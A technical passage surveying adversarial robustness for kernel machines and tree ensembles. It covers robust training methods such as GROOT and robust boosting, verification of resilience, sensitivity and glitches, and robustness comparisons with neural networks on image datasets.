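The theorem extends to kernel SVMs, but there the attacker moves φ(xᵢ), the point that represents xᵢ in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel the training data are always separable in that space, so the regularisation term is again only an upper bound. Xu and colleagues show that, for common kernels, a small change to an input causes a small change in feature space. Protecting against small changes in feature space therefore protects against small changes to the inputs too, but it also guards against points that correspond to no input.

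The kernel certificate was loose for the same reason. In the one-feature model with γ = 10, it reached only 0.11 for an input with r* = 0.7. Training with such a loose certificate penalises the model for attacks that nobody can carry out.

Experiments provide only modest evidence that regularisation improves robustness. When Yadav and colleagues varied its strength in their kernel machines, robustness hardly changed until the regularisation was strong enough to reduce accuracy. Narrowing the kernel had a clearer effect, but this should be interpreted cautiously because Han and Rubinstein found that a narrow kernel can also make gradient attacks fail even when adversarial examples are nearby.

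### Penalising the input gradient

Yadav and colleagues train against changes to the input itself. Finding each point's worst change exactly is a nonconvex problem, so they approximate the score near each training point by a straight line. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the score can then change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. For two classes they minimise

Σ [log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

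The logarithm is the logistic loss, the middle term penalises steep scores at the training points, and the last term is ordinary regularisation.

The same one-feature model with γ = 1 gives a small example if we treat its support vectors as the training points. The point at 0 belongs to class +1. Its score is 0.63, its loss is 0.43 and the score's gradient is −0.74. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.074, so training uses a loss of 0.50 for this point. The true worst-case loss, at 0.1, is 0.46. The penalty overstates the increase because it assumes that the loss rises as fast as the score falls, while the logistic loss rises more slowly.

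To reduce the penalty, the model needs more freedom than an ordinary kernel machine has. Each training point therefore contributes a second term, based on the derivative of the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel with one feature, this term is

βᵢ · 2γ(x − xᵢ)exp(−γ(x − xᵢ)²)

It is zero at xᵢ but has a slope of 2γβᵢ there, so it can flatten the score around a training point without changing its value at that point. In the example, setting β to 0.2 for the point at 0 reduces the gradient from −0.74 to −0.34 and the true worst-case loss from 0.457 to 0.443. It also moves the other training point's score from −0.63 to −0.49, which is less firmly in class −1, so training has to balance the two effects.

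The approximation ignores curvature, so a low training loss does not certify that the model is robust. The method also needs a smooth loss and a smooth kernel. Yadav and colleagues applied it to kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel rather than to an SVM, whose hinge loss has a corner.

With ten classes, 60,000 images and 784 pixels, the full model would have 471 million coefficients. Restricting its form cuts this to about 48 million but makes the training problem nonconvex again.

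Adversarial training made the kernel machines harder to attack on three sets of small images, and they generally had the largest estimated r* of the models compared. But on Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained model had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training took about 900 seconds instead of 5 for two classes, and about 24 hours instead of 30 seconds for ten.

Changing the loss may be an easier first step. Under L∞ perturbations of up to 40/255 on KMNIST, ordinary kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 16.2% for an SVM with the same type of kernel. Logistic regression also lost some accuracy on unaltered images. All these figures come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, especially when a model has been trained to flatten the gradient that the attacks follow.

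### Robust splitting in trees

Ordinary tree training scores each threshold by how it splits the training points in their original positions. But an attacker could move any point within ε of the threshold to the other side. In 2019, Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh proposed scoring each threshold by the worst split an attacker could produce by moving these points.

Suppose class A has training points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.48, class B has points at 0.52, 0.8 and 0.9, and ε is 0.05.

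| Split | Uncertain points | Errors on clean data | Worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.35 | none | 1 | 1 |

Where an ordinary tree splits at 0.5, a robust tree splits at 0.35, which misclassifies the point at 0.48 but reduces the worst-case error under attack.

Training programs usually compare splits by impurity instead of counting errors. The Gini impurity of one side is the probability that two points drawn from it at random, with replacement, belong to different classes. The impurity of a split is the average over its sides, weighted by their size. In this example, the impurity is 0.5 before any split. Splitting at 0.5 reduces it to 0, but an attacker can raise it to 0.44 by making the two middle points swap sides. Splitting at 0.35 gives an impurity of 0.25 whatever the attacker does.

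Twenty uncertain points can be arranged in more than a million ways. The fast version of the 2019 method tries only four: leave the points where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or make them all swap sides. This can miss the worst case. For example, suppose each side has one A and two Bs that cannot cross, and two more As lie just left of the threshold. The four arrangements give an impurity of at most 0.47. Moving only one of the two As leaves two As and two Bs on each side, which gives an impurity of 0.5, the same as without the split.

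### GROOT and optimal robust trees

GROOT, which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2021, finds the worst arrangement directly. A split is useless when both sides have the same mix of classes, so the attacker does best by making the two mixes as similar as possible. For two classes, a formula gives the number of points to move. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, this adds only a constant amount of work per split.

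GROOT also lets users set limits for each feature and choose which class attacks. With ε = 0.03, if only class B can move, a split at 0.485 makes no errors even in the worst case, because the A at 0.48 stays on the left and the B at 0.52 can move no lower than 0.49. If both classes can move, every split makes at least one error in the worst case.

GROOT is still greedy. It chooses one split at a time, so it can miss two splits that help only in combination. Vos and Verwer later formulated training a whole tree as a MILP. A training point counts as correct only if every leaf it can reach within the budget predicts its class, and the solver searches for the tree with the most correct points.

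They also found a way to compute a lower bound on the number of worst-case errors for any classifier. If the permitted ranges of an A and a B overlap, an attacker can move both points to the same place, where no classifier can get both right. The program forms as many such pairs as it can, using each point at most once, and any classifier must make at least one error per pair. In the example with ε = 0.05, only 0.48 and 0.52 form a pair, so the minimum is one worst-case error, which the split at 0.35 achieves.

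Vos and Verwer found that the greedy methods already came close to the optimum. Because the computation needed to find an optimal tree grows quickly with the tree's depth and the amount of data, optimal trees are probably most useful for checking how far a faster method falls short of the optimum.

### Robust boosting

Robust splitting protects a single tree, but in a boosted ensemble the other trees affect which points are vulnerable. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore keep a running total, for each training point, of the worst output an attacker could obtain from each existing tree. They choose the next tree's thresholds and outputs together to reduce the exponential loss exp(−m), where m is the point's worst-case score for its correct class.

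Before the first tree, every m is 0, so the six points in the example have a total loss of 6. A split at 0.5 can reduce the worst-case total only to 5.66, with outputs of about −0.35 and +0.35. A split at 0.35 can reduce the worst-case total to close to 3.46, with an output of about 0.55 on the right and a large negative output on the left.

For one-split trees, training uses the exact worst case instead of this total. For deeper trees, the total is only a bound, like the per-tree maxima, but training with it can still work well. On cod-rna, with an L∞ budget of 0.025, robust training raised the exact robust accuracy of the depth-4 trees from 62.4% to 78.7%.

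### Accuracy, robustness and training time

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared these methods on six datasets. For each dataset, the researchers set the L∞ budget so that attacks could overturn about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. They tuned every method, including the ordinary forest, for both clean and robust accuracy, and verified the results with the exact MILP. Each cell below gives the median accuracy on unaltered inputs, then robust accuracy.

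| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Forest with 2019 robust splitting | GROOT forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97% / 86% | 95% / 88% | 97% / 86% | 94% / 83% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 92% / 83% | 94% / 88% | 94% / 92% | 92% / 90% |
| German credit | 73% / 70% | 74% / 71% | 70% / 69% | 73% / 72% |
| Adult (income) | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% |
| Malware | 58% / 41% | 60% / 57% | 59% / 58% | 60% / 60% |
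| Payment fraud | 77% / 10% | 76% / 73% | 77% / 76% | 78% / 78% |

Robust training made a large difference on the malware and fraud datasets and a moderate one on ionosphere. On the other three datasets, the tuned ordinary forest did about as well, so tuning an ordinary forest for robustness is worth trying before a special training method.

The fraud result needs careful interpretation because the ordinary forest in the table lost almost nine-tenths of its correct predictions rather than the expected tenth. The researchers had tuned it separately from the forest they used to choose the budget, but that alone seems a weak explanation for such a large gap. A model can also become robust by predicting the most common class for nearly every input, and the researchers suspected that some ordinary boosted models did this on the fraud dataset. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore include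 the error rate for each class.

Training times differed far more than accuracy. GROOT took between 0.4 and 3.2 seconds, and the forest with the 2019 splitting method took between 0.15 and 4.1 seconds. Robust boosting took from 11 seconds on wine to 47 minutes on fraud. TREANT, an older robust method that solves an optimisation problem at each split, took 48 minutes on the 351 ionosphere records and was no more robust than GROOT, which took half a second. TREANT did not finish within the time limit on the three largest datasets.

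Models that were fast to train were not always fast to verify. The GROOT forests and those with 2019 splitting took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while the robustly boosted models took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. Both times matter during tuning, which requires training and verifying many candidates. The models also differed in the number and depth of their trees, however, so the training method may not be the only cause.

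Adding random noise to the training data was an unreliable substitute, because random changes seldom resemble the most damaging ones. Noise raised robust accuracy from 83% to 88% on the ionosphere dataset but lowered it from 70% to 50% on German credit.

### Adversarial boosting

Another approach is to attack the model during training and add the successful attacks to the data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this for a boosted ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s:

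1. Attack the current ensemble from each of the 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels to make the score as wrong as possible.
2. Add the altered images to the training set with their correct labels.
3. Train the next tree on the original and altered images.
4. Discard the altered images and repeat.

Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images, although no single tree was trained on more than 24,000 images. The greedy attack was fast enough to make this practical. The trees also had to be deeper, with up to six levels of splits instead of four.

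The hardened ensemble made about four errors on 1,990 test images, compared with five for the original. An attacker apparently had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model in the comparison, including a Gaussian SVM. But it was less robust than the original under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

The losses are better established than the gain. The MILP solver did not finish on the hardened ensemble, so its distances are only upper bounds on r*. Under L1, L2 and L∞, these bounds were below the original ensemble's exact distances, so the losses are certain. Under L0, a better search might find attacks that change fewer pixels, which would reduce the gain.

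Kantchelian and colleagues do not explain the loss. One likely reason is that an L0 attacker can change a pixel by any amount, so training against one does not discourage thresholds very close to common pixel values. Tiny changes to many pixels could then cross many thresholds at once. The attack used in training should therefore use the same distance measure and limits as the attack the model will face.

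### Switching between equally accurate trees

Some users need a single small tree that people can read, and such a tree can be hardened only slightly against attack. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, analyse rule lists, which are trees that branch on one side only. Suppose a lender's list begins "if the applicant has defaulted before, refuse" and continues "otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve". An attacker can make the list refuse anyone it would have approved by changing only the answer about past defaults.

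Suppose that 400 of 1,000 past applicants deserved approval and the first rule wrongly refuses 20 of them. If every rule tests one yes/no feature and predicts the majority class of the records that reach it, an attacker who changes one feature per record can raise the error rate by at least (400 − 20)/1,000, or 38 percentage points. Such a list can be robust only if one class is rare.

This attack is not always realistic. For example, an honest applicant would not invent a past default in order to be refused. Many yes/no features, such as "income above 50,000", also come from measurements, so one flip may represent a change of 1 or of 100,000.

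The proposed remedy uses a Rashomon set, a collection of different trees that fit the data almost equally well. These sets are often large. On six datasets, Hsu and colleagues found between about 100,000 and 1.5 million small trees that were nearly as good as the best one. An operator who detects an attack on the tree in use can switch to another tree in the set without retraining.

To classify more of the attacked inputs correctly than the old tree does, the new tree has to disagree with it on some of them. If the old tree classifies 40% of them correctly and the new one gives a different answer on only 10%, the new tree can be right on at most 50%. In the experiments, trees that disagreed more with the old tree on ordinary data tended to be better at resisting adversarial examples made against the old tree. The correlation was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets.

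However, switching does not increase r* for any individual tree, and an attacker who learns which tree is now in use can start again. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues also report the accuracy of whichever available tree did best against the attack, but an operator would have to identify that tree without knowing the correct answers for the attacked inputs.

Letting many trees vote works well only if the trees fail on different inputs. Suppose an attack fools each of 101 trees 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, a bound from Hsu and colleagues limits the chance of a wrong majority to about 0.015%. If the failures of any two trees can have a correlation of up to 0.2, their bound rises to 52%, which is too high to be reassuring. An attack designed against the vote could also fool each tree more often.

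Publishing a varied set of trees can expose the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records, then used a program to reconstruct those records from up to 200 of the trees. The reconstruction was more accurate when the published trees differed more from one another. Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping most of the set private, which also makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for the next switch.

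## Verifying behaviour away from the test points

Robust accuracy measures robustness only at the inputs in the test set. A model can be robust at all of them and still be fragile at nearby inputs that are just as plausible. For example, suppose a model has one feature and one threshold, at 0.5, and an attacker can change the feature by up to 0.05. The model classifies the test inputs 0.40, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.62 correctly, and none lies within 0.05 of the threshold, so its robust accuracy is 100%. If the test set had contained 0.46 and 0.54 instead of 0.44 and 0.56, robust accuracy would have been 50%.

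A larger random sample makes this kind of luck less likely, but it proves nothing about inputs outside the sample. Several newer methods prove properties of a tree ensemble over whole regions of the input space.

### Resilience

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) call a classifier stable at an input if no permitted change to the input alters the prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. They call it resilient at a test input if it is robust there and stable at every input in a chosen neighbourhood. The definition requires only stability in the neighbourhood because nobody knows the correct classes of the inputs in it. In the example, a neighbourhood of 0.02 around 0.44 includes 0.46, from which the attacker can cross the threshold. The same happens at 0.56, so resilience is 50%.

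To check this, Calzavara and colleagues first find where the model is stable, without using any test data. One of their examples is a tree that first tests whether x₁ ≤ 10. If it is, the tree tests whether x₂ ≤ 5, and otherwise whether x₂ ≤ 8. It predicts +1 if the second test passes and −1 if it fails. The attacker can change one feature by up to 1.

1. At each node, record which inputs arrive unchanged, which can arrive only after a change, and how much of the attacker's budget the change uses. For instance, inputs with x₁ between 10 and 11 can reach the left branch, but then the attacker can't change x₂ as well.
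2. Compare leaves of different classes. If an input reaches one unchanged and can reach the other after a change, mark it as unstable.
3. Treat all other inputs as stable.

Three regions are unstable: x₂ between 4 and 6 when x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ between 7 and 9 when x₁ > 10, and x₂ between 5 and 8 when x₁ is between 9 and 11. The input (8, 6.5) is outside all three, so the tree is stable there. The tree is not resilient at that input for a neighbourhood of 0.6, because the neighbourhood reaches down to x₂ = 5.9, which is in the first region.

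For an ensemble, the program collects the unstable regions of the individual trees and bounds the ensemble's predictions on each. It discards regions where the class cannot change, splits undecided ones at the trees' thresholds, and stops after a set number of rounds. Any region still undecided counts as unstable, so the program may understate the stable region but never overstates it. An ordinary verifier then checks each test input. An input counts as resilient if it passes this check and its whole neighbourhood lies in the stable region, which gives a lower bound on resilience.

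Ordinary verifiers can prove resilience in common cases, although Calzavara and colleagues write that they cannot readily do so. If the attacker can change every feature by ε and the neighbourhood extends by η in every feature, resilience is the same as robustness with a budget of ε + η. For an attacker who can change only one feature, as in their experiments, one box-shaped query per feature is enough. The advantage of the separate analysis is that it runs once per model and its result can then be used with any test set.

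A deployed classifier can also decline to answer outside the stable region. If the attacker's changes are reversible, any answer it gives for an altered input is the class it would have predicted for the original. This helps a lender who sees only the altered application, although the prediction for the original may also have been wrong.

The table shows results for single trees on the breast-cancer data, with an attack budget of 0.15 on one feature and a neighbourhood of 0.05. The robust trees come from TREANT.

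| Depth | Training | Robust accuracy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ordinary | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| 3 | robust | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| 5 | ordinary | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| 5 | robust | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| 7 | ordinary | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| 7 | robust | 94.1% | 79.3% |

Robust training improved robust accuracy but reduced resilience. A likely reason is that it moved thresholds only just beyond the attacker's reach. On the other two datasets, diabetes and cod-rna, the robustly trained models still did better on both measures.

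In another experiment, Calzavara and colleagues randomly shifted every test input within its neighbourhood 100 times. With the widest neighbourhoods, the best and worst robust accuracy typically differed by 4 to 7 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered inputs varied less. Results on the small datasets need some caution because sampling error alone can be large. It is around 4 points for the diabetes test set, which has about 150 records.

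The analysis took less than a second for a single tree, seconds for nine trees, and about 16 minutes for 17 trees, using 20 threads. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound. For ensembles of hundreds of trees, an ordinary verifier with an enlarged budget is more practical.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

A lender may want to know whether changing only an applicant's age could ever change the decision. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call a model sensitive to a set of features if it assigns different classes to some pair of inputs that differ only in those features. Neither input is given in advance, and the chosen features can change by any amount.

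The three-tree example is sensitive to x₁ because, with x₂ above 0.6, raising x₁ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.5 to −2.5. To exclude narrow decisions, an evaluator can require a confidence gap p between the two inputs, so that one has a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.15, these limits are 65% and 35%. The example's highest score, 0.5, corresponds to a probability of only 62%, so the ensemble is not sensitive at that level.

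Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for one chosen feature and trees of depth 3. They add that it stays hard when the number of trees is fixed and their depth grows, but this would imply P = NP, because with a fixed number of trees a program can try every combination of leaves for both inputs in polynomial time. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to trees with one split, using the Subset Sum problem.

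This example reuses the numbers 3, 5 and 8, with a target of 11. Each number gets a yes/no feature and a tree that outputs the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more tree tests the chosen feature and outputs −11.5 for "no" and −10.5 for "yes". If the other trees' outputs add up to 11, switching the chosen feature from "no" to "yes" moves the score from −0.5 to 0.5. For any other whole-number total, the switch doesn't change the score's sign, so the model is sensitive to the chosen feature exactly when some of the numbers add up to 11.

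This makes sensitivity harder to check than robustness around one input, which can be checked in polynomial time for one-split trees under L∞. Sensitivity is harder because the search must also find suitable values for the features not under examination. If the number of those features is fixed, sensitivity can also be checked in polynomial time for one-split trees.

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of yes/no variables. It creates two copies of each threshold test, one for each input, and forces the copies to agree for every feature outside the chosen set. Other variables track which nodes each input passes through. The tool rounds the leaf values to a fixed precision, always in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find. A "not sensitive" answer is therefore a proof that no such pair exists, but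 a reported pair can fall slightly short of the required gap. For 100 trees at the precision used in the tests, each score could fall short by about 0.1.

The table gives average times per feature with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour. The comparison is with an SMT encoding.

| Model | Trees | Sensitive features | SensPB | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer, robust | 4 | 18% | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
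| breast-cancer, ordinary | 4 | 36% | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| cod-rna, ordinary | 80 | 100% | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| MNIST, two classes, robust | 50 | 0% of 10 tested | 14.9 s | timed out |
| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 100% | 331 s | timed out |
| HIGGS, ordinary | 100 | 100% of 10 tested | 1,188 s | timed out |

Some SensPB runs on ijcnn1 and HIGGS also reached the limit, so the percentages for those models may leave out undecided features.

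A "not sensitive" answer is a strong guarantee for a feature that should never decide an outcome alone. A "sensitive" answer is much less informative, because on three of these models every feature with a reported result was sensitive. A credit model should also be sensitive to some features, such as income.

Varshney and colleagues returned to MILP. A direct adaptation of Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding was slower than SensPB, but an improved version was about ten times as fast as earlier methods. It handled up to 800 trees of depth 8 and, for the first time, more than two classes.

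### How much of the input space is sensitive

One sensitive pair could be isolated or one of millions, so Naik and colleagues count the sensitive cells. A cell is a box of constant score, and it is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across at most d thresholds, leads to a cell whose score differs by more than a gap G.

In the three-tree example, with x₁ as the chosen feature, d = 1 and G = 2, all six cells are sensitive because crossing either threshold on x₁ changes the score by 3. Yet the three cells with x₂ ≤ 0.6 have scores of −1, −4 and −1, so moving between them never changes the class. The count covers changes in score, so an evaluator who cares about decisions has to add the condition that the class changes too.

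Their tool, XCount, uses algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a decision tree over yes/no variables in which identical parts have been merged, and a program can add or subtract two diagrams directly. Adding up the whole ensemble in one diagram soon exhausts the memory, so XCount divides the problem:

1. Fix the chosen features to one pair of nearby settings, such as x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₁ between 0.3 and 0.5.
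2. Remove the branches that each setting rules out, and subtract one version of each tree from the other.
3. Add up these differences and mark the combinations of the remaining features for which the total exceeds G.
4. Repeat for every pair of settings, and estimate how many different cells the results contain.

The last step is difficult because results overlap. The cells with x₁ between 0.3 and 0.5 can be sensitive through the threshold on either side, so adding the counts would include them twice. XCount keeps a random sample of cells instead. Before adding cells from a new result, it deletes any sampled cells that the new result also covers. When the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. If 300 cells remain at a rate of 1 in 1,024, the estimate is 307,200 cells.

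The test settings guaranteed an estimate within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, and the next best tool solved 721. It finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, so it is not yet practical for large ensembles.

Naik and colleagues also compared models trained on an income dataset with different strengths of L1 regularisation, which penalises large leaf values. Stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive cells and barely affected accuracy. The count can therefore reveal differences between models with similar accuracy.

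Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. This limits the share of cells, which can differ from the share of applicants because a cell that contains no applicants counts as much as one that contains thousands. Adding thresholds also changes the number of cells, even if no prediction changes. To limit the share of applicants in sensitive cells, a regulator would need to weight each cell by how often applicants fall into it.

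### Glitches

A model that accepts a student with a grade of 8.65 but rejects otherwise identical students with 8.6 and 8.7 is probably wrong about at least one of them. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch as three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in one feature only, with x in the middle. The output at x must be either lower than both the others or higher than both. The size of the glitch is

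min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

where the denominator is the distance between the outer values of the feature. In the three-tree example with x₂ above 0.6, the score is 0.5 at x₁ = 0.3, −2.5 at 0.4 and 0.5 just above 0.5. Both jumps are 3 and the distance is about 0.2, so the size is about 15.

If the output can change by at most L times the distance moved, no glitch is larger than L/2, because the distance from x to the nearer of x⁻ and x⁺ is at most half the distance between them. A tree ensemble has no such L because its output jumps. For a Gaussian support vector machine, the kernel inequality used for certification gives L = ‖w‖√(2γ).

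Finding a glitch of a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. One tree that tests the same feature twice can produce a glitch, although Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch needs thresholds on the same feature in two different trees.

Their tool, Vikriti, extends the robustness MILP to three unknown inputs, which must agree on every feature but one. Its encoding also requires the class to change and then change back, which the general definition does not. It would therefore not detect the dip from −1 to −4 and back in the lower row of the three-tree example.

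Vikriti found glitches in all 15 models in the main experiment. On 14 of them, it took between 0.006 seconds and about seven minutes to find one larger than 0.001, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and on five models the search reached its 5,000-second limit without proving that it had found the largest. The largest glitch found was smaller in the robustly trained model than in the ordinary one for breast-cancer (0.018 against 0.07) and diabetes (0.022 against 0.112), but about the same for ijcnn1 and webspam.

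Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches indicate real faults better than ordinary adversarial examples do, because a model's decision has to change somewhere. They call an adversarial example "anticipated" if the training data near the test input include both classes. The evidence is mixed. On the robust diabetes model, 389 of 392 adversarial examples were anticipated. On the robust ijcnn1 model, only 35 of 258 were, and another 86 of the 258 had too little training data nearby to tell.

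The most concrete case is a breast-cancer model that uses measurements from cell images. More concave points in the cells' outlines usually mean that cancer is more likely. But when this measurement increased slightly and the other features stayed fixed, the model's predicted probability of cancer fell sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

### Inputs that never occur

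A search over the whole input space can find failures on inputs that nobody will submit. Varshney and colleagues show two MNIST images that differ only in the chosen pixels and are classified as 3 and 8, but both are meaningless blobs. Glitch searches have the same weakness when the solver can set the other features freely. A proof that no failure exists in the whole space avoids this problem because it also covers the real inputs.

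Varshney and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. One is to prefer pairs whose feature values are common in the training data, scoring them by multiplying the frequencies of the individual values. This treats the features as independent, so an applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the same job could still score well. The other is to exclude regions with little training data, which can rule out such combinations. Resilience stays closer to the data because it considers only the neighbourhoods of test inputs. Even there, a neighbour may be impossible if a feature takes only whole numbers.

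A search can stay close to the training data if its purpose is to check how a model treats ordinary applicants, since rare inputs matter little there. A security test should also cover rare inputs, because a fraudster can deliberately submit an unusual application. It should exclude only records that break the rules on valid inputs.

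## Measured robustness compared with neural networks

Comparisons between model families can mislead when researchers measure each family differently. A solver can compute r* exactly for many tree ensembles, but for an SVM with a nonlinear kernel or a large neural network, researchers usually have only a bound from an attack or a certificate. If the exact r* of a tree ensemble is smaller than an attack's estimate for an SVM, the SVM may be more robust, or the attack may have missed closer adversarial examples.

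### Seven models on one digit task

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven standard models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They then searched for the nearest attack on each of 100 test images that all the models classified correctly.

| Model | Test error | Distance to the nearest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Linear model, L1 regularisation | 1.5% | exact |
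| Linear model, L2 regularisation | 1.5% | exact |
| Maxout network | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | upper bound from an attack |
| Gaussian SVM | 0.25% | upper bound from an attack |

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four distances, and the Gaussian SVM was apparently the hardest. The maxout network has one unit per class, and each unit outputs the largest of 30 linear functions. Its results were very similar to the ordinary neural network's.

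On this task, the trees were less robust than the linear models and the maxout network. This is well established because all of those distances are exact. The comparison with the SVM is less certain. The SVM's γ was 0.04, and Han and Rubinstein's gradient descent succeeded for every digit at a γ of 0.05, so flat regions probably did not stop the search. But a successful attack can still be much further away than the nearest one. The SVM's lead over the ordinary network is a difference between two upper bounds, so either model could be more robust. The same is true of the hardened tree ensemble's lead over the SVM under L0.

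The ranking also applies only to ordinary training, since robust training can make boosted trees much harder to fool. Among the linear models, the one with L1 regularisation, which concentrates the weights on a few pixels, was clearly easier to fool than the one with L2 regularisation.

### Certificates for SVMs and networks

Ranzato and Zanella compared certificates instead of attacks. They ran their SVM verifier, SAVer, on the first 100 MNIST test images, which were also used to test the neural network verifier DeepPoly. The table gives the percentage of images certified at each L∞ budget.

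| Budget | Gaussian SVM | Polynomial SVM, degree 9 | Network with adversarial training | Network with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 98.9% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 97.8% | 92% | 25% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

Ranzato and Zanella read the network percentages off published charts, so they could be wrong by a few points. The polynomial SVM's percentages fit a total of 90 to 92 images rather than 100, probably because the researchers left out misclassified images. Neither problem could explain the gap at 0.030. The small sample couldn't explain it either, since 80 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of roughly 71% to 87%.

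The difference between the verifiers matters more. A low certified percentage can mean that a network is fragile or that DeepPoly's bounds are loose for it. Results from Yadav and colleagues suggest that the 10% is low largely because the bounds are loose. They attacked an ordinarily trained convolutional network on QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and it still classified 96.4% of the images correctly. It was a different network, and attacks overestimate robustness, but 96.4% is far above 10%.

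Other networks also have much stronger certificates. In Tjeng and colleagues' complete verification, a network was robust on 95.6% of the MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1, more than three times the largest budget in the table. Ranzato and Zanella's comparison therefore shows that the Gaussian SVM's predictions were stable on these images, but not that SVMs are more robust than neural networks.

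### Kernel machines and networks under the same attacks

Yadav and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained SVMs, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, with both Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. They compared these with fully connected neural networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet (a much larger one). For each type of model, they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images.

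They ran two gradient attacks on the image models, projected gradient descent and a variant that adjusts its own step size, and reported the lower robust accuracy. The table shows results for ordinarily trained models under projected gradient descent with L∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Budget | Gaussian SVM | Laplacian SVM | Laplacian ridge regression | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
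| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 50.7% | 69.1% | 66.3% | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20/255 | 8.3% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| KMNIST | 0 | 93.1% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| KMNIST | 8/255 | 83.0% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| KMNIST | 20/255 | 49.5% | 60.4% | 69.5% | 57.6% | 30.7% |
| KMNIST | 32/255 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 1.0% |

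On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines did much better under attack than either convolutional network. On the handwritten characters of KMNIST, WideResNet was the most accurate at an attack budget of 8/255, but its accuracy fell sharply at larger budgets, and the Laplacian models were well ahead of it by 20/255. The Gaussian SVM did worse than LeNet at every budget up to 40/255. A similar reversal occurred on QMNIST, where WideResNet kept 98.3% accuracy at 8/255 and Laplacian ridge regression kept 96.5%, but at 32/255 WideResNet fell to 1.7% and Laplacian ridge regression to 61.8%.

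Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are natively more robust than neural networks. Their results support this for larger perturbations and for clothing images, but WideResNet would be the better choice for a user who expects only small changes to handwritten characters.

### The strongest result for kernel logistic regression

Logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel had the largest advantage. On KMNIST with a budget of 40/255, it kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1%. For the median KMNIST image, the estimated r* of logistic regression was nearly twice that of either adversarially trained network.

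The researchers had trained the two networks to resist changes of up to 16/255 but tested them against changes of up to 40/255, two and a half times as large. A network trained for 40/255 might have done better, though perhaps with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

All these figures also come from attacks. For this type of model, Yadav and colleagues report their SPSA check for gradient masking on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, but not on KMNIST, where they measured the 73.4%. With the same type of kernel and the same budget, the SVM's accuracy was 16.2% according to the main text and 3.9% according to an appendix table. The choice of loss may explain the gap between the SVM and the logistic model, but the gap is also a reason to try a stronger attack on the logistic model. That would help rule out the possibility that the original attack missed adversarial examples.

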